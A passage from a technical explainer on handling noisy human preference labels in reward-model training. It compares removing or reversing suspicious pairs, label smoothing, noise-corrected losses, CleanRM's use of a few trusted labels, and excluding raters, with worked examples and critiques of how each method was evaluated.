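Removing pairs improved the score on all four datasets, while reversing labels reduced it on three. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Reversing the label does not fix a bad prompt, and some of the labels were already correct.

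The gains from removal may therefore come more from better prompts than from fewer rater mistakes. Keeping complex prompts, without checking any labels, raised the score considerably on two datasets. The benchmark cannot separate the two effects because, as Yeh and Li acknowledge, nobody knows which labels were wrong.

The benchmark's measures of success also favour cleaning. Reward models chose which pairs to remove, and another reward model, which may share their biases, scored the results. The second measure, the win-tie rate, counts ties in favour of the cleaned version. If a fifth of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, the rate is 60% even though cleaning made no difference. The rate was also based on only 200 prompts. By Lee's formula, even with 200 decisive judgements, only win rates of about 61% or more can be reliably detected.

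Average score and win-tie rate sometimes conflict. With the training method CPO, removing flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 lowered the average score from 6.92 to 4.31, but the cleaned version had a win-tie rate of 70.5%.

### Reversing labels

Reversing a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 60 out of 100 suspicious labels are wrong, reversing them all leaves 60 right and 40 wrong. If only 40 are wrong, reversing them all leaves 60 wrong, so it is better to leave them as they are. When about half are wrong, the group has little value either way, and removing it is safer.

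In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels in different random orders. They then averaged each pair's score gap (chosen minus rejected) across the models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average even after training on the label.

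The researchers sorted the pairs by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on the validation set, but reversing the labels in those tenths made the data useful for training. Models trained on the next two tenths did about as well as guessing. In one pair with almost no gap, the user requested help with a running routine, and both answers were questions about what the user had in mind.

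GPT-4 also tended to disagree with the labels with low gaps, agreeing with 16% of labels in the lowest group of the validation set and 96% in the highest. This is good evidence that the method finds labels that other models would disagree with, but it does not prove that the raters made mistakes. If most raters prefer long answers, the reward models will learn to score long answers higher, and a sincere vote for a short answer may get a negative gap. Reversing that label would wrongly record the rater as agreeing with the majority.

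The test scores depended on whose labels the researchers treated as correct. Ordinary training reached higher accuracy on the original validation labels than training on corrected labels did. Training on corrected labels gave more stable results on GPT-4's labels and on pairs where those labels matched the human ones. Wang and colleagues interpret the higher score on the original labels as overfitting to noise, but it could also reflect real human preferences that GPT-4's labels miss.

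*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared original and reversed labels more directly. They trained a reward model on people's labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of summaries. They then trained a chatbot on each version of the labels and had another language model compare its answers with those the chatbot gave before preference training.

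| Dataset | Win rate with original labels | Win rate with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 59.4% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts, the improvement on HH-RLHF is too large to be sampling error, but the improvement on summaries could be. Neither comparison shows how people would judge the answers.

Xu and colleagues used the reversed labels as the correct answers in all their other experiments, which tested a way to save money on raters. A language model labels every pair, and people correct only those that a reward model flags as doubtful. With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, the final reward model reached 91.8% accuracy. But the human labels and the answer key had both been through the same correction, which had changed a quarter of people's choices, so the 91.8% doesn't measure agreement with the original raters. The result does support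 concentrating effort on doubtful pairs.

### Label smoothing and noise-corrected losses

Instead of deciding which labels are wrong, a developer can change how strongly the reward model learns from them. *Label smoothing* treats every label as slightly uncertain. If P is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice, the training loss becomes

−(1 − α) log P − α log(1 − P),

where α is a small number such as 0.1. Ordinary training on a label pushes P towards 1, while smoothing stops rewarding confidence above 1 − α. With α = 0.1, that limits the score gap on a clear pair to 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the harm from suspicious labels and also helped on the clearest pairs, where the reward model otherwise learned superficial patterns.

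Smoothing does not undo random flips, though. If 80% of careful raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip, A gets 68% of the labels. Smoothing with α = 0.2 then lowers the model's target probability to 61%, even further from the true 80%.

A *noise-corrected loss* works in the opposite direction. For a known flip rate ε, it is

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the other choice] / (1 − 2ε).

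For the wedding-dress summaries, where the model gives A a probability of 0.69, the ordinary loss is 0.37 for a label of A and 1.17 for a label of B. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are 0.10 and 1.44. If the careful choice is A, the recorded label will be A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.37, the same as the ordinary loss for a careful label.

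The correction makes individual labels more influential, because the difference between the two losses grows from 0.80 to 1.33. With little data, this can make training less stable. The correction also depends on a good estimate of ε. In the example where A gets 68% of the labels, a developer who assumes a flip rate of 30% instead of 20% will teach the model that 95% of people prefer A.

### Using a few clean labels

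The flip rate also varies between pairs, and noisy labels alone generally can't show how. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it using a small set of trusted labels, which could come from experts or repeated judgements. The method scores single responses that people have marked as good or bad. In its model, a good response is marked bad with probability μ and a bad response is marked good with probability ν, and both probabilities can differ for every response.

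A small neural network first predicts μ and ν for each response, and the method uses these predictions to estimate what the mark would have been without errors. It then matches the estimated marks to the trusted ones using optimal transport, which finds the match between two collections with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is higher if the marks differ or the responses have different meanings. The network adjusts its predictions to reduce the total penalty.

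In the second stage, the reward model trains with a corrected loss. For a response with a good mark, the loss is

[(1 − ν) × loss for "good" − μ × loss for "bad"] / (1 − μ − ν),

and the formula for a bad mark swaps the roles of μ and ν and of the two losses. When both chances equal ε, this becomes the simpler formula above.

The researchers tested CleanRM on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and added artificial errors to the rest, at rates that depended on the response. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each model explained. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that scores 0 does no better than always predicting the average.

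| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One flip rate for every response | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate rate for each response made a large difference on HelpSteer. CleanRM's advantage over the best competing method was smaller, and several methods had a lower average absolute error. But chatbots trained with CleanRM's reward models were safer. On one safety test, an eight-billion-parameter chatbot scored 0.67 without correction, 0.75 with the best competing method and 0.79 with CleanRM.

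For a dataset of 100,000 labels, a 5% clean set means 5,000 trusted labels, which take a lot of expert work. In a further test, about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training labels, gave most of the benefit. The method does not cover comparisons between two outputs, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work.

Deciding which labels to trust is a harder problem. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two suitable responses, one practical and one more sympathetic. They suppose that the "true" preference is for the practical one and treat votes for the other as errors, even when raters sincerely value emotional support. If all the trusted labels come from experts who prefer practical advice, CleanRM will correct the reward towards their taste. As with gold pairs, agreement among a varied group of people is a safer standard than one expert's choice.

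### Removing whole raters

Most of this evidence comes from artificially flipping labels or removing individual pairs. Direct tests of excluding raters from real preference data are much rarer. OpenAI's summarisation project found that leaving out raters who agreed less often with the researchers did not help the reward model. It gave no figures, and it had already screened its raters and dismissed the weakest, so excluding raters might help more in an unscreened crowd.

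Huang and colleagues come close to such a test. On MultiPref, using their reliability estimates raised the trained chatbot's Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. But the method classified 29% of pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping more ties.

Results on their second dataset, HelpSteer2, make it even less clear that the gains came from finding poor raters. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated all the first labels as one person's, all the second labels as another's, and so on. Each of these "raters" may have been a mixture of many people, yet the method still raised the win rate from 35.0% to 36.7%.

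A developer can run a better test by training three reward models: one on all the labels, one without the labels from raters who failed repeats or gold pairs, and one with the same number of labels removed at random. The third model shows how much accuracy the developer loses just by having less data. The test labels should come from new raters who have not gone through the filter. If they come only from raters who passed, the second model may score higher just because it has learned those raters' tastes.
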